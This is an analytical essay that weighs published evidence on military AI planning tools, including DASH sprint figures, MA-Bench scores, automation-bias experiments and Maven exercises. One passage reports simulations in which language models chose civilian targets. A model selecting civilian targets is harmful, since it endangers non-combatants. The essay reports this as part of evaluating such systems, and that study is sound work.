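In each DASH sprint, programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. The table's figures come from three official accounts: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

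| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Speed and options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Five coding teams; American and Canadian battle managers | Decide which actions toward a target, or toward someone who needs rescue or supplies, are possible, allowed and desirable | The same people, first without the tools and then with them | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid options | Machine errors about equal to human errors |
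| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Seven coding teams; battle management crews | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Crews without machine help | Under ten seconds; 30 times as many options | Accuracy about equal |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Seven coding teams; American, Canadian and British operators | Plan a sequence of actions, such as a bomber's route with its refueling and other support | People without the AI tools | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best machine 97% viable; people 48% |

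DASH 1 has the clearest published design. Battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then through a similar one with the prototypes. Because the same people did both, differences between crews can't explain the result, but everyone used the prototypes second, after practicing on the first scenario. That practice may explain part of the gain, though it is unlikely to have made them seven times faster on its own. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the trial, described the software's error rate as "not bad for a week's worth of coding" and called the analysis initial.

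The best-known number from DASH 2 is larger. AI wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than a human staff, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, citing Major General Robert Claude. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives Claude's underlying figures: the staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The 400 is apparently a ratio of time per option:

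(960 seconds ÷ 3) ÷ (8 seconds ÷ 10) = 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400

A commander waiting for a set of options waits 1/120 as long, which is still a large reduction. The higher figure also credits the software with seven extra options, whether or not anyone wanted them. Claude said the machine's options were not necessarily all workable, and expected to need "a human in the loop for the foreseeable future" to check them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported more bluntly that the algorithms could still propose nonsense.

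Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem. In one case 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be invalid. The U.S. Department of War says a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. That may well be true, but this estimate was made after the trial, in which the officers used the 70% version.

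The results of DASH 3 look much better, but they compare the best machine with typical human performance. That machine was faster than people and right twice as often. Picking the winner raises the score even when the competitors are equally good. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 options, and each option had an 80% chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 91%. The Air Force has not published the other six teams' scores or the number of options behind the winner's 97%.

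The human score of 48% is also odd. In the two earlier sprints, people and machines made errors at about the same rate, but here trained operators produced unworkable options more than half the time. The operators may have struggled because planning a whole sequence is harder than matching one weapon to one target. The judges may also have been strict, or the operators new to this kind of task. Henley does not identify the judges or say whether they knew which options came from software.

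Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The two findings are compatible, because a plan with no invented facts can still contain errors, such as giving a bomber too little fuel to return. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part and had been skeptical, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such outputs are useful, but someone still has to finish them, and the published times do not show whether that work was included.

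These tasks also took only minutes and were well below the level of a theater headquarters. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in the Scale AI blog post *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, say that writing an operational plan takes two years. Saving 18 minutes on each of a hundred small decisions would save only 30 hours. The Air Force announced another DASH series for 2026, but in June of that year *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

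### Fourteen students against two

A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College came closer to headquarters work. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes how 14 students did a mission analysis in the usual way while two others worked from the same scenario with AI agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent read all the documents and listed tasks, assumptions, constraints and available forces. Another did the intelligence section. A third combined their work into a timeline and mission statement, and a fourth wrote the briefing.

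The 14 students needed about five hours, including slides and rehearsal. The pair needed two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The pair finished in about 60% less time and used four staff hours, compared with about 70 for the students.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The agents could describe maps but not draw them, so the intelligence section scored only 30%. Some risk assessments were missing because nobody had told the agents to write them. The agent that wrote the briefing had no access to the original scenario, so it could not detect what the other agents had left out.

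Even if officers had spent another ten hours drawing maps and filling gaps, the total would have been 14 staff hours instead of 70. The saving in labor is therefore more convincing than any of the DASH speed figures, although it comes from one trial with one team on each side.

The quality score is harder to trust. On this scale, 100% means an exact match with the human product, so an AI briefing that improved on the students' work would lose marks for being different. Weist and Kepley think the AI's mission statement was clearer than the human one, but the score cannot reflect that. They do not say who gave the ratings. They also used models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which was already old when they published in April 2026, so newer models might well close some of the gaps, especially the one in graphics.

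### The 36% claim

Scale AI advertises a figure for the same planning step. The fullest public description is in *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), the Media Monitor item from October, which reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization." The item presents the result alongside Thunderforge but does not state outright that the teams used Thunderforge.

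The public accounts omit the name of the testing organization, the number of teams, whether they were working staffs or students, the scenario they were given, and who scored the results and how. Scale AI offers an eBook with "real-world results" to readers who register, but the public page for it gives none of these details. Since the Media Monitor item ends by describing the eBook, the Breaking Defense text it summarizes may have been promotional.

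The 36% saving is not implausible. It is far more modest than the DASH figures, and control groups would be an improvement on testing everyone in the same order. But the reliability of the result depends heavily on the number of teams. If equally good staffs differ by about 25% in how long they take, a trial needs about nine teams with the software and nine without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of 36%. With 14 people per team, as at the staff college, that is about 250 people. If staffs differ by 50%, the trial needs more than thirty teams on each side. With only two or three teams per side, a gap of 36% could easily be luck.

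"36% faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a 100-hour job takes 64 hours, or that the team works at 1.36 times the speed and takes about 74. Either way, the saving applies to mission analysis, one of the seven planning steps. If that step took a quarter of the planning time, a 36% cut would shorten the whole process by 9%. Scale AI's broader claim about "strategic and operational planning time" would be true only if the other steps sped up just as much, and no public evidence shows that they did.

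In the same month, researchers mostly from Scale AI published *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a detailed test of how well language models do mission analysis. *MA-Bench* does not mention the 36% trial. It explains that there were no human-written analyses to compare with the models' work, because each would take a planning team a week or more. A controlled trial that had already scored human teams would have been the obvious source to cite, but secrecy or a contract may have prevented it, so the omission is only a small reason for doubt. For now, the 36% is best treated as a company's report of a test that nobody outside the company can evaluate.

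### Tests of models without a staff

Testing a model by itself is cheaper than assembling 250 people, and much more of this work is public. Early studies looked mainly at speed. COA-GPT, a 2024 program by Goecks and Waytowich, takes a mission as text or images, adds military doctrine to the prompt and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). Goecks and Waytowich scored its plans by the outcomes of simulated engagements. In principle this is a better test than checking plans against doctrine, since a plan that follows every rule can still lose. However, the result depends on how well the simulated enemy fights. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) applies game theory to planning against an opponent.

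MA-Bench is the most informative recent test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents like the ones a staff would receive. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. Each of twenty models had to write a mission analysis of at most 3,000 words. Experts had drawn up a checklist of 1,257 yes-or-no items in advance. Most were points a good analysis should contain, and the rest were specific mistakes it should avoid. Another AI model graded every analysis against the checklist.

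Points carry a weight of 9, 5 or 2 according to their importance, and mistakes cost 5 or 9:

score = (weight of points made − weight of mistakes made) ÷ total weight of all points

If a crisis had points worth 9, 5 and 2 and one possible mistake that deducted 9, an analysis that made only the first two points would score 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. One that made all three points but also the mistake would score 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44. This ranking seems right, since a commander can recover from a missing detail more easily than from a rumor presented as fact.

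The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. The sixteen models in the main comparison included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that they had to infer. They were good at listing constraints (72%) and poor at working out what information the commander would need for the coming decisions (31%). At least 60% of the points they missed were plain omissions. The average analysis also contained about four of the listed mistakes, such as treating an intelligence assessment made with moderate confidence as confirmed.

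One case from a fictional crisis over Cuba shows why omissions are hard to catch. The packet names seven governments that have offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited the right paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong, but the next officer, who had to telephone the embassies, would not have known which ones to call.

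Another of Claude's three analyses of the same crisis named all seven. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues average repeated runs, which is sensible for ranking models, but a headquarters that asks once gets a single analysis and can't tell how complete it is. Averaging also hides failures that happen every time. A content filter cut off every analysis Claude Fable 5.1 wrote of one crisis and four out of five of another. Military versions may have different filters, and a staff would want to check them before a crisis.

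Nobody gave the task to a human staff, so the 62% does not show that models are worse at it than officers, who would surely miss things too. The models also received everything in one prompt. A system with several agents, one of them checking for omissions, might do better. MA-Bench could test such a system but has not yet done so.

Still, the pattern matches the account of at least one practitioner. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser for Army intelligence, praised AI for recognizing targets but said in November 2026 that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Damchik thinks analysis is partly an art. A simpler explanation is that models are better at repeating what a document contains than at noticing what follows from it, which may change with the next few generations of models.

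Completeness is only one part of a plan's quality. Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found what they call critical gaps. Answering a legal question correctly is different from following the law while planning. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, came closer to testing the latter by having models choose targets in simulated operations. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, so these rates are out of date, but the nearly fourfold difference between them is another reason to retest a planning system when its model changes.

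Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) describes a German project that tested tactics against each other in simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. The tactics that language models wrote usually lost to those of specialized AI agents. This is modest support for leaving campaign planning to specialized programs, though naval tactics differ quite a bit from it.

None of these tests graded a complete operation order. The staff college came closest when it judged the AI's mission statement clear, but a mission statement is one sentence of an order that may run to hundreds of pages.

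### How the set-up shapes the result

How much faster planning software appears than a staff depends on when timing stops. In DASH 2, a staff took 16 minutes and the software took eight seconds, which makes the software 120 times faster if timing stops when its options appear. If an officer then needed six minutes to read the ten options and two more to repair the chosen one, a usable plan would take just over eight minutes, and the software would be about twice as fast. Halving the time is still worthwhile, and only this second figure matters to the aircrew waiting for orders.

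The baselines were also weak. In DASH 1 the battle managers did nearly all of the work themselves with their existing tools, and the staff college's human team had little AI support. Almost any decent software would improve on that. Some of the gain in DASH 2 might also have come from conventional scheduling algorithms rather than AI models. A trial with a third group using good conventional software would show how much the AI adds.

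Judges can make an even bigger difference. Boyce (2026) reports that faculty panels at the Army War College gave four commercial models the school's oral comprehensive exam, and no examiner failed any of them. One of the four was Gemini 3.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 41% of the items right in MA-Bench and came near the bottom. The tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other. But an oral examiner can ask a model for more, whereas a model scored against a checklist loses credit for every item it leaves out. Headquarters staff who read a finished document also see only what the model wrote, and they have no checklist to show them what is missing.

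Expert judges disagree even when they have a checklist. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items for MA-Bench and split evenly on 26 of them. The AI grader matched the majority on 78% of the rest. This level of agreement is good enough to compare a strong model with a weak one, but when a trial relies on one or two judges to report "equal or higher quality", part of the result may reflect those judges' personal preferences.

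A trial's rules and scenario also affect its results. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit, the average score rose by about 0.1 and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. The models can evidently produce more useful material than fits in a document of normal length, so a buyer who tested them without a limit would see higher scores, but the staff would have a longer document to read. In DASH 3, the simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. This was a reasonable workaround, but it made the tools' task easier than that of officers in a real operations center, who have to read forecasts.

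### What a better trial would measure

A convincing trial would randomly assign whole staffs to work with or without the software, hide from the judges which staff wrote each plan, and publish every team's result. Most importantly, it would give each plan to an opposing team that is free to react, and the judges would score how much of the plan still works after several moves. A plan that looks complete on paper may depend on the opponent doing what the staff expects, and software that writes plans from the same assumptions every time could be unusually predictable.

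Those opponents should probably be people for now. Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's studies director, said on November 30, 2026, that the service intends to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also admitted that the fog of war, even for American forces, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". If an AI opponent that saw everything clearly played against a plan from a similar model, the game would be a weak test of either the opponent or the plan.

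The organizers should also plant errors in the documents, such as an outdated channel depth or a brigade listed in two places, and record when each staff finds them. A staff with AI could finish its first draft a day earlier than one without, but find the errors two steps later and lose that day to rework. Timing only the first draft would miss this loss.

Finally, the trial should count everyone's hours, including those of the people who set up the agents and repair their output. Few such figures exist, even where the potential saving is large. According to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a research partnership between the Air Force and MIT, military cyber protection teams can take three to four months to plan a mission, and the developer of a tool that drafts their plans expects it to save many staff hours. Counting staff hours on a few missions before and after the tool is introduced would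 test that forecast.

Some of the benefit may not appear as saved time. A staff that finishes its three options early can use the afternoon to develop a fourth, or to check with the port whether the channel is 11 meters deep. A trial that measures only speed would miss this, so some of the staffs should get the same two days with and without the software, and the enemy team can test which plans are better.

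## Experiments on how people approve machine recommendations

Timed trials measure what software and staffs produce, but an officer still has to accept or reject the result. Researchers study that decision by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, can lead a person to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

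Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) says that identification errors by Patriot air defense systems helped cause two accidents that killed three people in 2003, when military practice favored the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification.

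### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then got a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, about 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answer. The share peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. These percentages measure willingness to follow a machine rather than mistakes, since much of the advice was right.

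Kahn and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, they estimated statistically that about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the comparison group's changed to match the AI when it was wrong. The headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right.

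They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make aversion by far the more common failing. That figure is doubtful because it rests on 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easy rounds in which a cadet got AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was already right and got matching advice had nothing to change but was still counted as rejecting good advice.

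The cadets' response to reliability is more convincing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public and were better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with the public's 52%.

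Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants had to give an answer for every aircraft. This is a serious gap for planning staffs because the language models in MA-Bench failed mostly by leaving things out, and an officer can't fix an omission by rejecting sentences the model wrote.

### What soldiers do when they can check, and when they can't

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the test closest to real targeting. It used a replica of an actual military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers,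 reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendations. It is weaker evidence that they check them, because someone who approved nearly everything from both sources would also show no preference for the machine. The gap may have closed because the extra information helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, or only because it made the software more persuasive.

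How far people follow a machine seems to depend heavily on whether they can see the answer themselves. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference. The trainees knew labels could be wrong, and they could look for the rifle or the camera themselves. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

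In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in about five seconds, each marked as enemy or civilian, then asked them to recall the mark on one image without letting them look again. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The task shows how people behave when they are unsure and have nothing to check against, though Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of real targeting.

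A staff officer with a list of targets or truck movements is somewhere between these two situations. The records exist, but opening them takes minutes, and the officer can't see the bridge. None of the experiments tested a whole staff with legal advisers, so how far their results apply to a headquarters is partly a guess. Staff officers have colleagues, procedures and often hours instead of seconds, all of which should help. Lawyers help less with factual errors, because they judge whether a strike is lawful given the facts in the file. If the software has listed a school as a barracks, the lawyer may be relying on the same wrong entry as everyone else.

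Advice can also sway people when there is no right answer to check, as when a commander compares courses of action. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choices anyway.

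Officers' stated views on AI are a poor guide to how they approve its recommendations, because an officer can sincerely distrust AI and still approve the 240th recommendation of the day without reading it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.68 for AI that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous AI.

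### Language models, haste and lost skill

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, a useful comparison because doctors, like staff officers, are trained professionals who have to answer for what they sign. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently left a lot of good advice unused.

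Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even very experienced people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review adds that the fluent prose of language models could increase people's trust further, though none of the studies it found had tested this.

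Time pressure has a smaller measured effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Earlier studies summarized in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggest that hurried people stay with whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's. In a headquarters, the machine's answer will usually come first, because the officer starts from a finished recommendation.

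In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at sticking with a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice. Participants tended to defer more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher, which is the opposite of what the Israeli experiments would suggest. That difference was not statistically significant, so the Israeli result deserves more weight for targeting.

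There is little evidence on whether people lose skills by relying on AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. They had apparently learned the AI's bad rule, which is different from losing a skill. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the fear that officers who seldom make hard judgments will lose the ability to make them, as a theory but did not test it. Testing it would mean following the same officers for years. The worry is still reasonable, because someone who has never built a target list by hand may not know which entries look odd.

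### What it costs to check 300 recommendations

Suppose a headquarters gets 300 recommendations a day from its software and 5% of them, or 15, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 3 get through. If haste cuts the catch rate to 30%, 10 or 11 get through. This assumed drop is much steeper than the pathology experiment would suggest, but the radiologists show that professionals can perform that badly.

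Reviewing 300 recommendations a day for 10 minutes each takes 50 hours, which would occupy more than six officers full-time for eight hours. A headquarters that can spare only two officers has about three minutes per recommendation. It could instead spend the full 10 minutes on each of the 60 recommendations that would be hardest to reverse, which takes 10 hours in total, and accept more risk on the rest.

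The next table shows what an inspector would see if the reviewers never rejected a good recommendation.

| Errors per day | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 3 | 96% |
| 15 | 30% | 10.5 | 98.5% |
| 15 | None | 15 | 100% |
| 3, after the software improves | 80% | 0.6 | 99.2% |

Careful reviewers of the improved software approve a higher share of recommendations than hurried reviewers of the old version. A 99% approval rate can therefore be consistent with careful review. Review may still be careless when the rate is 96%, because reviewers may have rejected some good recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes more generally that agreement with an AI does not show whether the person was right to agree.

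The rejection rate alone is no more informative than the approval rate, since the two add up to 100 percent. It becomes informative when someone checks afterward which rejections were justified. Time per item is more useful, because an officer who takes five seconds to approve a recommendation based on four documents has not read them. Press reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues consider probably incorrect, drew attention for this reason. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the officer may have been on the telephone, so the system should also record which documents the officer opened.

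Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how carefully people review machine recommendations. If a headquarters put two known errors a day into the review queue for 50 days, careful reviewers would catch about 80 of the 100 and hurried ones about 30. Checking the planted errors would take 20 minutes a day. The queue should also include some sound but surprising recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

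### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. If that holds for military staffs, the remaining errors will become harder to catch as software improves, and planted errors could offset this. None of these experiments tested the idea. Planting errors is also risky in a system that executes orders after approval, because the system must reliably cancel any planted order that a reviewer approves.

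Two hurried reviewers would catch fewer errors than one with enough time. If each independently caught 30%, together they would catch 51%, and about 7 of the 15 errors would still get through, compared with 3 for the unhurried reviewer. The second reviewer would probably help even less in practice, because an officer who sees a colleague's approval already on the screen is hardly independent.

Forced justification requires the officer to write down a reason before approving. Kahn and colleagues cite research favoring designs that make users verify an output for themselves, which indirectly supports this approach. But Tossell and colleagues asked their cadets to explain each choice they made after getting advice, and most of those who had changed their choice once did so again. People can find reasons for whatever they have just decided. A narrower requirement, such as entering the date of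 the latest depth survey, would at least make the officer open the record.

The cadets' sensitivity to testing is the best argument for uncertainty displays, which show how reliable a recommendation is. A general warning is less useful and may have led the Australian trainees to ignore correct labels as well as wrong ones. Results on explanations are mixed. Hood (2023), in a study for the National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate with more explainable recommendations but used them reluctantly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Displays should probably favor facts an officer can check, such as the source and age of a figure, over a persuasive paragraph.

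The West Point results give some support for training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites medical work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had training in AI. But short courses may backfire, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background followed the AI most readily. This is only a hint, because their survey compared people whose backgrounds already differed and did not train anyone. Practice on the actual system's past mistakes seems likely to work better than an hour on how AI works.

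### Tired staffs without software

Staffs also approve carelessly when people have done all the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the embassy bombing in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The experiments partly support this argument. At West Point, cadets followed human analysts about as often as AI, and the three-month study found similar rates for human advisers and robots. Much of the apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice from any source.

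AI's largest effect is on the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At 10 minutes per target, review would take about 17 hours a year for the traditional process and more than eight hours a day for the AI system. A headquarters that adopts the software without adding reviewers gives each target far less attention, even if the average recommendation is better. Shereshevsky also argues, on theoretical grounds, that the extra targets could greatly increase destruction even if all of them were lawful, which no check for errors would prevent.

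A headquarters could test whether the software makes approval worse overall by planting the same mistakes in lists its officers wrote by hand and in lists from the software, then giving the reviewers a normal night shift to find them.

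## Exercises and daily staff work

American headquarters have tried these tools in exercises since 2020 and have used them for everyday office work on a large scale since December 2025. Most accounts come from people who built or championed the software, or from one office describing its own work, and lack a comparison group that did the same job without the software. They are therefore better evidence of how staffs use it than of how much it helps.

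### How the XVIII Airborne Corps made Maven work

The corps ran its first Maven experiment in August 2020. A rocket destroyed a tank on the training grounds at Fort Liberty, the first time American soldiers had struck a target found by an AI program, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by OODA Loop (2024). Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who led the corps' AI targeting work, said it showed "the art of the possible". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test did not go especially well. The strike showed that the process could work once, but soldiers still had little reason to rely on it, and one of them said it didn't work.

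*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps moved developers to 90-day cycles timed to exercises. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Company engineers worked beside soldiers and marines, taught them the software and noted what frustrated them. Sometimes two companies built the same function in competition. General Michael Kurilla, then corps commander, judged the project by how efficiently the staff handled targets, not by software milestones, so developers could drop ideas that did not help.

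Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They sometimes switched algorithms off. This is better evidence of supervision than a high or low approval rate, because the soldiers were responding to how the software performed. It probably helped that they could look at the images themselves. A planner who reads an agent's summaries of forty reports would find it harder to notice that the summaries were getting worse.

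Central Command ran a similar series of 90-day software exercises. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, recalls that users and engineers at first seemed to speak different languages. She welcomed blunt feedback such as "the worst software tool I've ever used in my life". Moore considered a tool successful if users said it saved them time, made them safer or helped them do their job. That standard gets rid of bad software, but users who save time don't necessarily know whether the output was right.

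### Twenty people and two thousand

In the best-known result of the corps' exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She gives no source for that number and does not report how many targets either group handled, how quickly it worked, or how many mistakes it made.

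Air Force documents from 2003 give a much smaller number for the cell itself. Orban's wartime press release, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, describes a 25-person team. The U.S. Air Force's statistical summary, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), lists 1,966 people in the entire air operations center on March 21, 2003.

| | Corps targeting cell, 2022 | Urgent-target cell, 2003 | Whole air operations center, 2003 |
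|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 20 | 25 | 1,966 |
| Job | Find targets, get approval and assign units to fire | Strike targets missing from the day's plan | Plan and direct the air campaign |
| Setting | Exercises | War | War |
| Published output | None | 156 time-sensitive missions; the same tools also handled 686 against other mobile or important targets | 41,404 flights in 30 days |

The 2,000 therefore seems to include nearly everyone in the air operations center, though no source confirms this. Most of these people did other work, such as arranging tanker flights, rescuing aircrews and planning the drop of almost 32 million leaflets. If they count as support for the 2003 cell, then those who supported the corps' 20 should also count, including engineers from at least 21 companies. The 2003 cell itself had 25 people, compared with the corps' 20. Even if Orban counted only one of three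 shifts and Probasco counted everyone, the reduction would be from 75 to 20, or about 73%, rather than the 99% reduction from 2,000 to 20.

The two groups also faced different problems. The 2003 cell redirected aircraft already flying over a country at war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reports that the wartime team had to estimate the danger to civilians before a strike. The most serious cases could go as high as the secretary of defense. An exercise can include such estimates, but nobody dies if they are wrong.

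The corps had better data than the 2003 cell. Maven gave the corps's artillery staff direct access to satellite images and highlighted the ones that analysts should look at. But the cell already had software that showed targets, aircraft and available weapons on one screen, and its officers said they had sometimes got help to special forces within two or three minutes.

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. This rate is not comparable to that of the 2003 missions, which averaged just over one an hour, because dismissing a target takes far less work than sending an aircraft. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to dismiss an empty field, but it leaves little time to estimate civilian harm.

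The claim has also become stronger with repetition. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the work had "required" a team of 2,000 in 2003, and they used "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI could do in other staff work. O'Callaghan has made a more modest claim, though he may have been describing a different job. According to Hvylya, who relays a report in The Economist, O'Callaghan told a podcast that Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, and that it has improved since.

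Maven probably saved the corps a lot of labor, since it replaced a largely manual process. But the corps helped with the study and supplied data from Maven, and the published numbers do not support a hundredfold saving. Those numbers are a poor basis for predicting how many people a logistics or air planning staff could do without.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, Transportation Command moved data scientists and engineers from another building onto its operations floor. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. He wanted a basic working version of each within 24 hours, so that the officers working beside the engineers could then ask for changes. This resembles the corps' method, except that the first version was meant to take one day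 instead of 90 and officers tested the apps during a real war.

The number of apps shows how fast the team built them but doesn't measure how much they helped. Samuelson says some are still in use, which suggests others are not, as is normal for prototypes.

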